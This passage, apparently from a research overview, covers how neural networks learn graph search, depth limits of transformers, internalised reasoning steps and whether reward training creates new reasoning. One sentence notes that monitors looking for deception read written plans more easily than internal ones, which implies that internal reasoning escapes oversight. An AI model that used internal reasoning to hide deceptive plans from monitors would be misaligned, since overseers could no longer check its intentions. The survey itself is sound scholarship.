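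They trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can only partly see. An agent with a failure rate below one half therefore needs a model even if it randomises its choices.

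"World model" here means only a set of probabilities for what happens next, which is closer to what Vafa and colleagues' orbit network had learned than to Newton's law.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves the model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem, and looking up an entry involves no search. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with n, so such a table would quickly become impossible to store. A network of ordinary size that could handle all of them would have to compute its answers, but the proof doesn't show how. It uses only the agent's choices, so it applies equally to an agent that searches and to one that has very good habits.

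## How many steps can a network search before it must write them down?

A transformer has to finish its internal planning within a fixed number of layers. In theory, one of ordinary depth could search many steps ahead in a single forward pass, but in experiments transformers rarely learn to look more than a few steps ahead unless their training also includes easier problems or written steps.

A transformer's layers run in order, which limits how many steps it can search before writing them down. Each layer runs once per forward pass and can use only what earlier layers have computed, so if step 2 needs the result of step 1, step 2 must happen in a later layer. A wider layer can do more calculations in parallel, but none of them can use another's result. Writing gets around this limit because the model feeds each word it writes back into the first layer and runs every layer again.

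### What depth allows

Theorists study this limit using graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), and the problem is to tell whether a route leads from one node to another. Much everyday reasoning has this form. If mammals have fur, and animals with fur shed, then proving that mammals shed means finding a route from "mammal" to "sheds" through these implications.

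Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, start from an earlier result that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for graphs of every size, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. They proved that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In their construction, the network records, for every pair of nodes i and j, whether a path of limited length leads from i to j. B₀(i, j) is true if i and j are the same node or an edge leads from i to j. Each round then doubles the limit:

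Bₜ₊₁(i, j) is true if Bₜ(i, k) and Bₜ(k, j) are both true for some node k

Two nodes are connected by a path of up to eight edges if some node is within four edges of both. Each round takes two layers, and the remaining work takes 18, so a graph with n nodes needs 18 + 2 log₂ n layers, with the logarithm rounded up. For 128 nodes, that is 18 + 2 × 7 = 32 layers, the depth of a small language model. With 80 layers, the limit is about 2.1 billion nodes.

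These figures are optimistic for real models. The construction needs n³ blank positions in the input as working space, or about two million for 128 nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out the weights themselves, so the proof doesn't show that training would find them.

Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. Handling a series twice as long took about five more layers, whereas doubling the width of a six-layer network let it handle only about seven more shuffles. Very short chains of thought don't solve the problem either, because in theory the number of written steps has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

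### Merging what each node can reach

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to search graphs and worked out how they did it. The network received a shuffled list of one-way edges, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path between them. Its method was much like Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. Suppose the path has eight edges:

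A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I

1. In the first layer, the activity for each node records the node one edge ahead. A's record contains B, and B's contains C.
2. In the second layer, A's record takes in B's, so it now extends to C. Likewise, C's record now extends to E, and E's to G.
3. In the third layer, A's record takes in C's and extends to E. E's takes in G's and extends to I.
4. In the fourth layer, A's record takes in E's and extends to I.

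Four layers therefore cover eight edges, and a fifth could cover 16. The network merges records for all the nodes at once because it can't determine in advance which ones it will need.

This works because a transformer can move information between any two positions, including A and E, which no edge joins. Graph neural networks often have a built-in constraint that lets information pass only along edges, and *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) explains that networks with this constraint need far more layers to solve connectivity.

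To identify the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed one attention weight at a time and noted which changes made the network less confident in its answer. They then changed the labels and positions of nodes to see what information each important weight depended on. Finally, they looked for an unbroken chain of merges from the input to the answer. They found one for almost all the examples they tested on successful networks, but not on an untrained network.

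Success depended heavily on the choice of training graphs. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did badly even at five steps. Another network was trained on 883 million examples that were designed so that shortcuts wouldn't work, with distances spread evenly up to 20 steps, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of every kind tested. When the training examples went up to only 12 steps, the network could handle 13 and 14 but no more.

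Training also became harder as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, adding parameters didn't reliably reduce the training needed to find a solution. Letting networks write out their search, including the dead ends, made the task easier, but they still struggled on larger graphs. The researchers concluded that greater scale wouldn't lead to robust search. This conclusion extrapolates far beyond such small networks, and the researchers acknowledged that much larger ones might behave differently.

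A network can sometimes avoid searching. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained transformers on facts about a single graph, so that the graph was stored in the weights instead of given in the prompt. On a grid whose edges point only right or up, a route leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. For example, you can get from (1, 2) to (3, 5), but not to (3, 1). A network that learns the coordinates needs only one comparison, however long the route is. Transformers learned such grids well, and larger transformers did better. They struggled with graphs made of many separate chains, which have no such simple coordinates.

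### A star with one right branch

Researchers who want to measure search therefore need a graph without shortcuts. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the star graph for this purpose:

```
      2 --- 9 --- 4
     /
    5 --- 7 --- 1 --- 8
     \
      3 --- 6 --- 0
```

Here the start is 5 and the goal is 8. (The middle branch is drawn further out but is the same length as the others.) Instead of the picture, the network receives the edges in random order, such as "1 8, 5 3, 9 4, 7 1", and the labels change from graph to graph. All three branches look alike from 5, so the only way to know that 7 is the right first step is to connect it to 8. Working backwards is easiest, because 8 leads only to 1, and 1 leads to 7.

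Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained networks to write the whole path (5, 7, 1, 8). On new graphs, the networks found the path about as often as if they had picked a branch at random, which is 20% of the time with five branches. This happened with small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and the non-transformer Mamba, even after they had fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly.

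Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the way language models train. When a model learns to predict the third node, its input already contains the correct second node, 7, so it can look up the edge that leads on from 7. The same lookup works for every node except the first one after the start, so only that node requires the network to look ahead. When the researchers started a trained network on a randomly chosen branch, it nearly always followed that branch to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. Networks that learned to write the path backwards from the goal did much better.

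Changing what the network has to predict can also help. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), transformers trained to predict several upcoming nodes learned to reason backwards from the goal. But *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that, on stars with five branches of length five, predicting several nodes at once failed, while learning the order in which nodes would appear gave perfect accuracy. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks trained to predict their own next internal state succeeded on every star tested. These changes contain no planner and no knowledge of graphs, but they are deliberate choices that make looking ahead more useful during training.

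Nagarajan acknowledges in an online *FAQ* that the dramatic failure depends on paths that don't branch, whereas natural language does. A story can continue in many ways after any sentence, so looking up the next link works less well.

### Where discovery stops

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the lookup trick by asking only for the first node after the start. They also trained each model on graphs of a single depth (the example above has a depth of three), so that it couldn't learn the method on short branches and extend it to longer ones. They left out depth two, where the answer is the node next to the goal.

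This gives the model an all-or-nothing training signal. Suppose it has ten options at each step, and only one, moving to the next node towards the start, is useful. At depth five, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences. If four steps are right and one is wrong, the answer is usually no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward the four correct steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan had made a similar argument about the first node in their task.

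Xu and colleagues tested each model on graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and counted a depth as solved if the model clearly beat chance for at least one of these branch counts. They also switched off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning so it had to answer directly.

| Model | Preparation for each kind of graph | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
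| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models handled many branches much better but could search only a few steps deeper. Without examples, GPT-5.4 also got no further than five steps. With examples, it answered correctly about 83% of the time at depth six with two branches, where guessing would give 50%.

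The small transformer first learned to name any node next to the start, which is no better than guessing a branch. At depth three, its accuracy then jumped to almost 100%, but at depth four it memorised the training graphs instead. In most of the successful networks, early layers attended to the goal and later layers traced the path back towards the start.

The small transformer had eight layers, which should be more than enough for four steps even at one step per layer. Using 16 or 32 layers didn't help, nor did widening the layers or adding attention heads. The models could carry out more steps than they could learn directly. Those trained at depth five still beat chance at depth eight, although training at depths six, seven or eight never produced a model that did better than guessing. When the models went wrong on longer branches, they often traced the correct branch but stopped before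 reaching the node next to the start.

Models no longer hit the ceiling once they could write down their steps. Xu and colleagues trained them to write the path from the goal back towards the start, which is 8, 1, 7 in the example. The Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates and solved graphs of depth 20, the greatest depth tested. Each written node had its own right answer, so training could correct one step at a time.

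These results are good evidence that training, more than the architecture, sets the ceiling at these depths. The exact numbers are less certain. Qwen 3-32B succeeded at depth five with four or five branches but failed with two or three, which should be no harder. GPT-4o failed with four branches but succeeded with three and five. Discovery therefore seems to depend partly on luck, and more attempts might raise the ceiling. More data might too. GPT-4o had only 100 training graphs of each kind, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more might have helped.

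GPT-5.4's result isn't strictly comparable, since its pretraining may have included practice on easier problems. OpenAI and its competitors have also released much stronger models since. Xu and colleagues hope the limit applies more widely, because people who monitor models for deception can read a written plan much more easily than an internal one. A single artificial task can't establish that the limit applies more widely, especially since real problems often have clues that make deep search unnecessary.

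### Why easy examples help

Saparov and colleagues' small transformers searched up to 20 steps ahead, while Xu and colleagues' transformer stopped at three. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of easy and hard problems in Saparov and colleagues' training data. The network learns to follow an edge from one-step problems, and a two-step problem then only requires doing so once more. With ten options per step, learning five steps this way means trying about 5 × 10 = 50 possibilities instead of 100,000.

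That comparison alone isn't conclusive, because Saparov and colleagues used thousands of times as many examples, and their network could pass information in both directions along the list of edges, whereas the later one could pass it only forwards. Frydenlund (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, training small transformers of the usual forward-only kind on up to 100 million freshly generated graphs. When every branch was four edges long, the transformers failed even with two branches. When Frydenlund mixed shorter and longer branches, or chose a goal at random along the branch instead of always at its end, they could learn the task by ordinary next-word prediction.

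The lookup trick was still available in these successful versions, so it can't fully explain the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan found. Frydenlund argues that networks need problems that contain smaller versions of the same task. But his methods worked only on small graphs, so easy examples don't remove every obstacle to learning search.

Training problems can also be too hard to teach a network the right method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle distances of up to 3ᴸ edges and no more. Each layer can join three stretches of path, so two layers can cover nine edges. They also trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs. The trained transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate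 ten-node chains, even though connected nodes in those graphs are at most nine edges apart.

The networks had learned a shortcut based on how many edges each node has. Two well-connected nodes in a random graph usually belong to the same group, so the shortcut often gives the right answer. Training reinforces it when a graph contains paths too long for the network to trace. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs from the training data, the networks learned to merge reachable sets instead. In this case, less varied data produced a more general method, because the network couldn't properly solve the graphs that were removed.

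A curriculum designed to teach search is an explicit constraint in the data, like Lake and Baroni's exercises. Ordinary text also contains problems of many lengths, so pretraining may provide some of the same help. That may not be enough, though, since the random graphs that Saparov and colleagues used also contained problems of different depths, but hardly any deep ones.

### Absorbing the written steps

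Written steps can also help a network learn a method that it later carries out internally, which researchers call internalisation. They first train the network to write every step, then gradually remove steps from the training examples until only the answer remains.

Xu and colleagues tried this with their small transformer. On graphs with two branches, the depth it could search without writing anything rose from three to six. The same architecture had failed at depth four when it had to learn the method without help, so it could clearly represent a longer search than it had learned that way. But with three or more branches, internalisation didn't get it past depth three.

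Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied when the process works. Their main task is adding a long series of numbers in clock arithmetic. On a clock with seven numbers, starting from 0 and adding 3, 5 and 6 gives running totals of 3, 1 and 0. Transformers failed to learn series of 15 to 25 numbers from the final answers alone, but learned them easily when they wrote out the running totals. After the researchers removed the totals one at a time, many four-layer networks, and even some with a single layer, could still give the answer directly.

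So the networks weren't fitting one written step into each layer. For the same number of weights, extra width helped more than extra depth. A network doesn't have to do a long sum in order, because it can add many numbers at once and then work out where the total falls on the clock. Tsilivis and colleagues also found that clocks with a prime number of positions were harder to internalise. A network can split a 12-number clock into a clock of three and a clock of four and handle them in parallel, but it can't split an 11-number clock this way. Written steps therefore seem easier to absorb when the task has a compact parallel solution.

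The networks often lost some generality as they internalised the steps. When the researchers changed how they chose the numbers to add, networks that wrote the totals did almost as well as before, while many of the internalised ones did much worse. In two examples they followed closely, accuracy on these altered inputs fell as the researchers removed more steps. The networks still answered familiar inputs correctly but had replaced the general procedure with something closer to a shortcut.

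Internalisation can still lead to a solution that direct training would probably never find. Suppose a network has to tell whether a hidden selection of 12 digits, each 0 or 1, contains an odd number of 1s. Knowing 11 of the 12 doesn't help, so a partly correct selection gives no sign of progress. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn such problems efficiently by writing a running answer, and can then learn to do without it. Theorists believe that learning from the final answers alone is impractically hard for large selections.

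Training may not need to remove the steps in a planned order. Tsilivis and colleagues mixed examples from the start, some with all the steps, some with fewer and some with none, and specified how long each answer should be. The same network could learn both to write the steps and to answer directly.

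## Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or bring out what was already there?

Xu and colleagues' models found long routes through star graphs once they could write down the steps, but the researchers had shown them which steps to write. Companies now train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, without prescribing the steps. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new ways of reasoning or only makes a model use what it learned in pretraining more reliably. The best-controlled experiments suggest that a model can learn new procedures this way, but that it builds them from steps it already knew.

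### What written steps make possible

Suppose a ball starts under the second of five cups, and a network has to read a list of swaps and give the ball's final position. If the first swap exchanges cups 2 and 5, the network can write "5", and if the next exchanges 5 and 1, it can write "1". Each time, it needs only the last number it wrote and the next swap, so the same few layers can handle a list of any length.

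*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that chain-of-thought steps extend what a transformer can compute by an amount that depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer of fixed depth can do |
|---|---|
| None | Can't track the ball through every list, or find every route through a graph |
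| About log n | Hardly more |
| About n | Imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, such as one that tracks the ball |
| About n² | Tell whether a route connects two nodes in a graph with one-way edges |
| Any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

For a list of 1,000 swaps, log n is about 10 and n² is a million, so the longest chains would take a great deal of computation. The limits again depend on widely believed conjectures, and the constructions use slightly idealised transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this theory, adds that a transformer with no limit on its written steps can carry out any computation.

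Like the earlier proof about depth, these results don't show how a network would learn what to write.

### Learning from right answers

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers took a pretrained language model and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes what they did instead:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic.
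2. A program checks the final answers, for example by running the code that the model wrote. A solution earns a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
3. The training program compares each solution's reward with those of the other solutions to the same question.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. Then it starts again with new questions.

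The comparison in step 3 uses this formula:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is a solution's reward. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and we count only the reward for correctness, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is the main reason to doubt that reward can create anything, since it can only reinforce what the model already produces at least occasionally.

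Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew much longer. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words that suggest checking or changing course, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was rare early in training and became common only after about 8,000 rounds. Nobody had shown the model examples of backtracking during this training or rewarded it for checking its work.

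The word counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because longer solutions contain more of most words. The use of "wait" also surged around the time the developers doubled the maximum solution length, at round 8,200. DeepSeek attributes a jump in accuracy and solution length to that change. The higher limit may also have made it worthwhile for the model to reconsider its work.

The habit probably wasn't new, either. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 2,048 solutions to very hard AIME questions from a model that had only been pretrained. Some of the correct solutions were long, and in them the model reconsidered its own work. This was a different model from DeepSeek's, but the result shows that pretraining alone can produce the behaviour. R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% also means that it had correct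 solutions to learn from when reinforcement learning began.

### At least one right answer in k attempts

Yue and colleagues wanted to know whether reward training lets a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach. They gave models k attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt was correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

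1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Imagine a test with two problems. Before reward training, a model solves the easier one in 30% of its attempts and the harder one in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the easier one in 90% and the harder one never. The average share of problems solved would be:

| Attempts at each problem | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

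Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models did better than their base models (the same models before reward training) with one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training run, the share of training problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved with 256 attempts fell.

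Because the base model might have reached the right number by a wrong argument, the researchers read its solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right. They found at least one valid argument for 24 of the problems. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests. The researchers concluded that reward training makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but doesn't give them new ones.

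Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A distilled model outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both had. Evidently, a model can learn new methods of reasoning from text.

There is good evidence for the narrower claim that these training runs mostly made existing solutions more reliable. But the test treats a solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts as something the model can already do. Without an answer key, a user couldn't pick it out from the 999 failures. Raising its frequency from one in 1,000 attempts to nine in ten is a large change, whether or not we call it new reasoning. The base models could also already solve many of the problems, so there was little reason for the training to produce anything new.

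Longer training may also matter. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported a contrary result, as summarised in Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). After prolonged reward training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. One of the programming models in Yue and colleagues' study had trained for 832 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Steps differ in size between projects, but Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

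### Two functions at a time

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task that the base model couldn't already do. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One removes repeated letters, and another reverses the order. Applying these two in turn to "balloon" gives "balon" and then "nolab".

They first taught Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, what each function does on its own. Then they trained copies of the model in different ways and tested the copies on functions left out of this second stage.

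| Second stage of training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on single functions | Below 25% | Close to zero |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reward on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model rewarded on pairs of functions was never trained on problems with three. It also solved about 15% of problems with four, up from 1%. Before this training, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards that mistake disappeared, and most remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

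The skill also carried over to Countdown, a number game in which a player might have to make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that could do the game's basic arithmetic moves solved 17% of three-number problems. After reward training on pairs of string functions but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had the same reward training but couldn't do the basic moves failed completely.

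On easy problems, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on hard problems it fell further behind. On problems with five functions, the reward-trained model's lead widened from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues therefore think the earlier study mixed problems that offered something to learn with others that didn't.

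Other experiments show how much the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through reward to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the parts but had never seen them combined didn't improve at all. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on four-function strings stayed below 3% with reward alone. Training first on combined examples raised it to 40–48%, and reward then added another 10 to 13 percentage points.

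These results probably conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model must sometimes have got right, whereas the models in the other two studies had to start with longer problems. When nearly every attempt fails, there is little to reinforce. The small transformers that searched graphs without writing anything out also struggled with long branches, and easier problems helped them too.

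The pattern also appears in ordinary mathematics. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with rewards on two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that practice on combinations improved the single skills, but practice on single skills didn't reliably improve the combinations.

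Some combinations of skills are harder to learn through reinforcement learning than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) sorted solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, by shape. The expression (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced because it splits into two equal parts, whereas a − (b × (c + d)) is nested to the right and has to be worked out from the inside. Models trained with rewards could use shapes that hadn't appeared in training, but they learned balanced ones first and stayed weak on those nested to the right.

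In most of *OMEGA*'s tests, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy rather than a new combination of skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports something similar for programs that simulate moving objects. The model could combine skills it had learned separately, but it almost never succeeded on different kinds of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path. The models in both studies are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the results don't show where the limit is now.

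### Habits that help a model improve

Two models can respond very differently to the same rewards. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained two models of about 3 billion weights on Countdown for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen 2.5 reached about 60% while Llama 3.2 reached only 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama did before the reward training began. To test whether this caused the difference, they briefly trained Llama, before its reward training, on examples of these habits written by another language model. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen.

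Llama improved just as much after training on examples that showed these habits but reached wrong answers. With examples full of meaningless placeholder text, its score stayed at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone didn't help. Reward then strengthened checking and backtracking, but it weakened the other two habits when all four were present.

The examples all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried data closer to that used in ordinary pretraining. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama again caught up with Qwen. Pages without the habits, rewritten the same way, helped little, so the rewriting was probably not responsible. The habits were uncommon even in collections of mathematical text, so two models could easily pick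 up different amounts of them.

This is strong evidence that a model's habits before reward training affect how much it gains from that training. Reward alone might still produce those habits, because the experiment covered only 250 training steps, which is a short run, and one game, Countdown.

### When researchers control the pretraining

All these studies started from models pretrained on vast amounts of text. Llama 3.1's training data included a great deal of computer code in which one function calls another, so Yuan and colleagues may have brought out an existing skill instead of creating one. To rule this out, Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a transformer from scratch on data they had generated themselves.

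The data came from an invented language with 20 symbols and fixed rules for replacing a symbol with a longer string. For example, if "a" can become "bc" and "c" can become "ae", then using the rules in reverse shortens "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". In pretraining, the network saw long chains of single steps in both directions. In reward training, it had to shorten a string to a given symbol within 256 tokens. It earned the reward if it used the right format and finished on the right symbol, even if its steps broke the rules.

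The harder problems didn't leave enough room to take one step at a time, so the network needed shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Its pretraining data contained no shortcuts. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reward training on only the three easier levels, it could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

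The researchers knew every rule, so they could check every step. The network first became better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. Later in training, most of the shortcuts the network used were ones it had found earlier.

Imitating successful solutions worked much less well than reward training, because some of those solutions contained invalid steps. Suppose an invalid step occurs in 2 of 4 successful attempts and in 10 of 12 failures. Imitation trains the model to copy the step from the two successes, while reward training makes the step less likely because it is more common among the failures.

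The most informative experiment varied the pretraining data. In one version, the shortening steps tended to come one after another. In another, they were about as frequent overall but more scattered. Only the first version prepared the network to discover many shortcuts. So besides learning the individual rules, the network needed pretraining examples that used them in succession.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which had to simplify logical circuits. Before reward training, the model rarely solved any of the circuits, even with 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels, using 16 attempts. In seven of nine cases, it also correctly applied a shortcut that it had never needed in training.

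This is the clearest evidence that reward can produce something new, though the gain is fairly modest. The pretrained network failed partly because the researchers had limited its space, and with more room it might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. With reinforcement learning, it gained compressed procedures, somewhat like a mathematician who no longer writes out every line of algebra.

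*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that later training can't draw out an ability that a model didn't acquire in pretraining. Its evidence is that a model became a strong reasoner after training on just 1,000 examples, which seem too few to teach reasoning from scratch. That is a reasonable inference about that model, but the general claim is true only if "ability" means the component skills, because the shortcuts weren't in the pretraining data. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that a model may have every part of a solution without ever having produced the whole.

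Better pretraining makes reward training more effective. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on human chess games, then on artificial examples of reasoning, and finally with reward training on chess puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining performed better after the same amount of reward training. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster.

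### The structure in human text

If the ingredients come from pretraining, the source of the pretraining data matters. A network that learns from video has to discover that a stool, an armchair and a throne have something in common, whereas a language model is trained on sentences in which people have already called all of them seats. Shanahan and Mitchell's five-year-old had to form the concept of a journey from her own trips, but a language model's training data contains the word in millions of contexts, along with departures, routes and delays. The textbooks and online forums in that data also contain worked reasoning, sometimes including the mistakes and how someone noticed them.

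The network is general-purpose, but people have already done much of the abstraction and recorded the results in the data it learns from. Describing these systems simply as function approximation on raw data is therefore misleading. Sutton made a related point when he said that language models take in a great deal of human knowledge.

Gandhi and colleagues' experiment is a reason to count the choice of training data as built-in structure. If they had added a backtracking component to Llama, everyone would have called it an explicit constraint. They got a similar effect by choosing which web pages to train Llama on. Lake and Baroni's exercises also put a bias into the data, and distillation uses training data to pass on a stronger model's methods.

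Designers also make choices that have nothing to do with pretraining text. DeepSeek instructed R1-Zero to reason before answering, so the model learned what to write but didn't discover on its own that writing out its reasoning is useful. DeepSeek also selected questions with checkable answers and set the length limit. These choices don't show a model how to solve an equation, but they do determine which kinds of reasoning are rewarded.

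However, a model can drop a habit it learned from text, whereas the architecture of a convolutional layer forces it to treat every position alike, whatever the data. Llama, for example, set fewer intermediate goals once they stopped earning rewards. R1-Zero began to mix English and Chinese within a single solution, which its developers hadn't wanted and later trained against. Habits from text therefore act more like Wilson's soft preferences than restrictions.

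Most of the text, such as a correction posted on a mathematics forum in 2010, also wasn't written to build a bias into a neural network, and the same general training method works for law, cookery and chess. Selecting pages because they show backtracking does put an explicit constraint in the data, but ordinary text is closer to what people learn from their culture. Children also get many of their concepts from adults who already have words for them, and an empiricist like Locke would count that as experience.

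Reasoning models are therefore good evidence that a network can learn to reason without a reasoning component in its architecture, but much weaker evidence that it could do so from pixels and sounds. Even Abdulsalam and colleagues' transformer, which never saw a human sentence, received a ready-made alphabet and long chains of valid steps. The Sokoban networks learned to plan without either, but they never had to invent a notation for writing a plan down.
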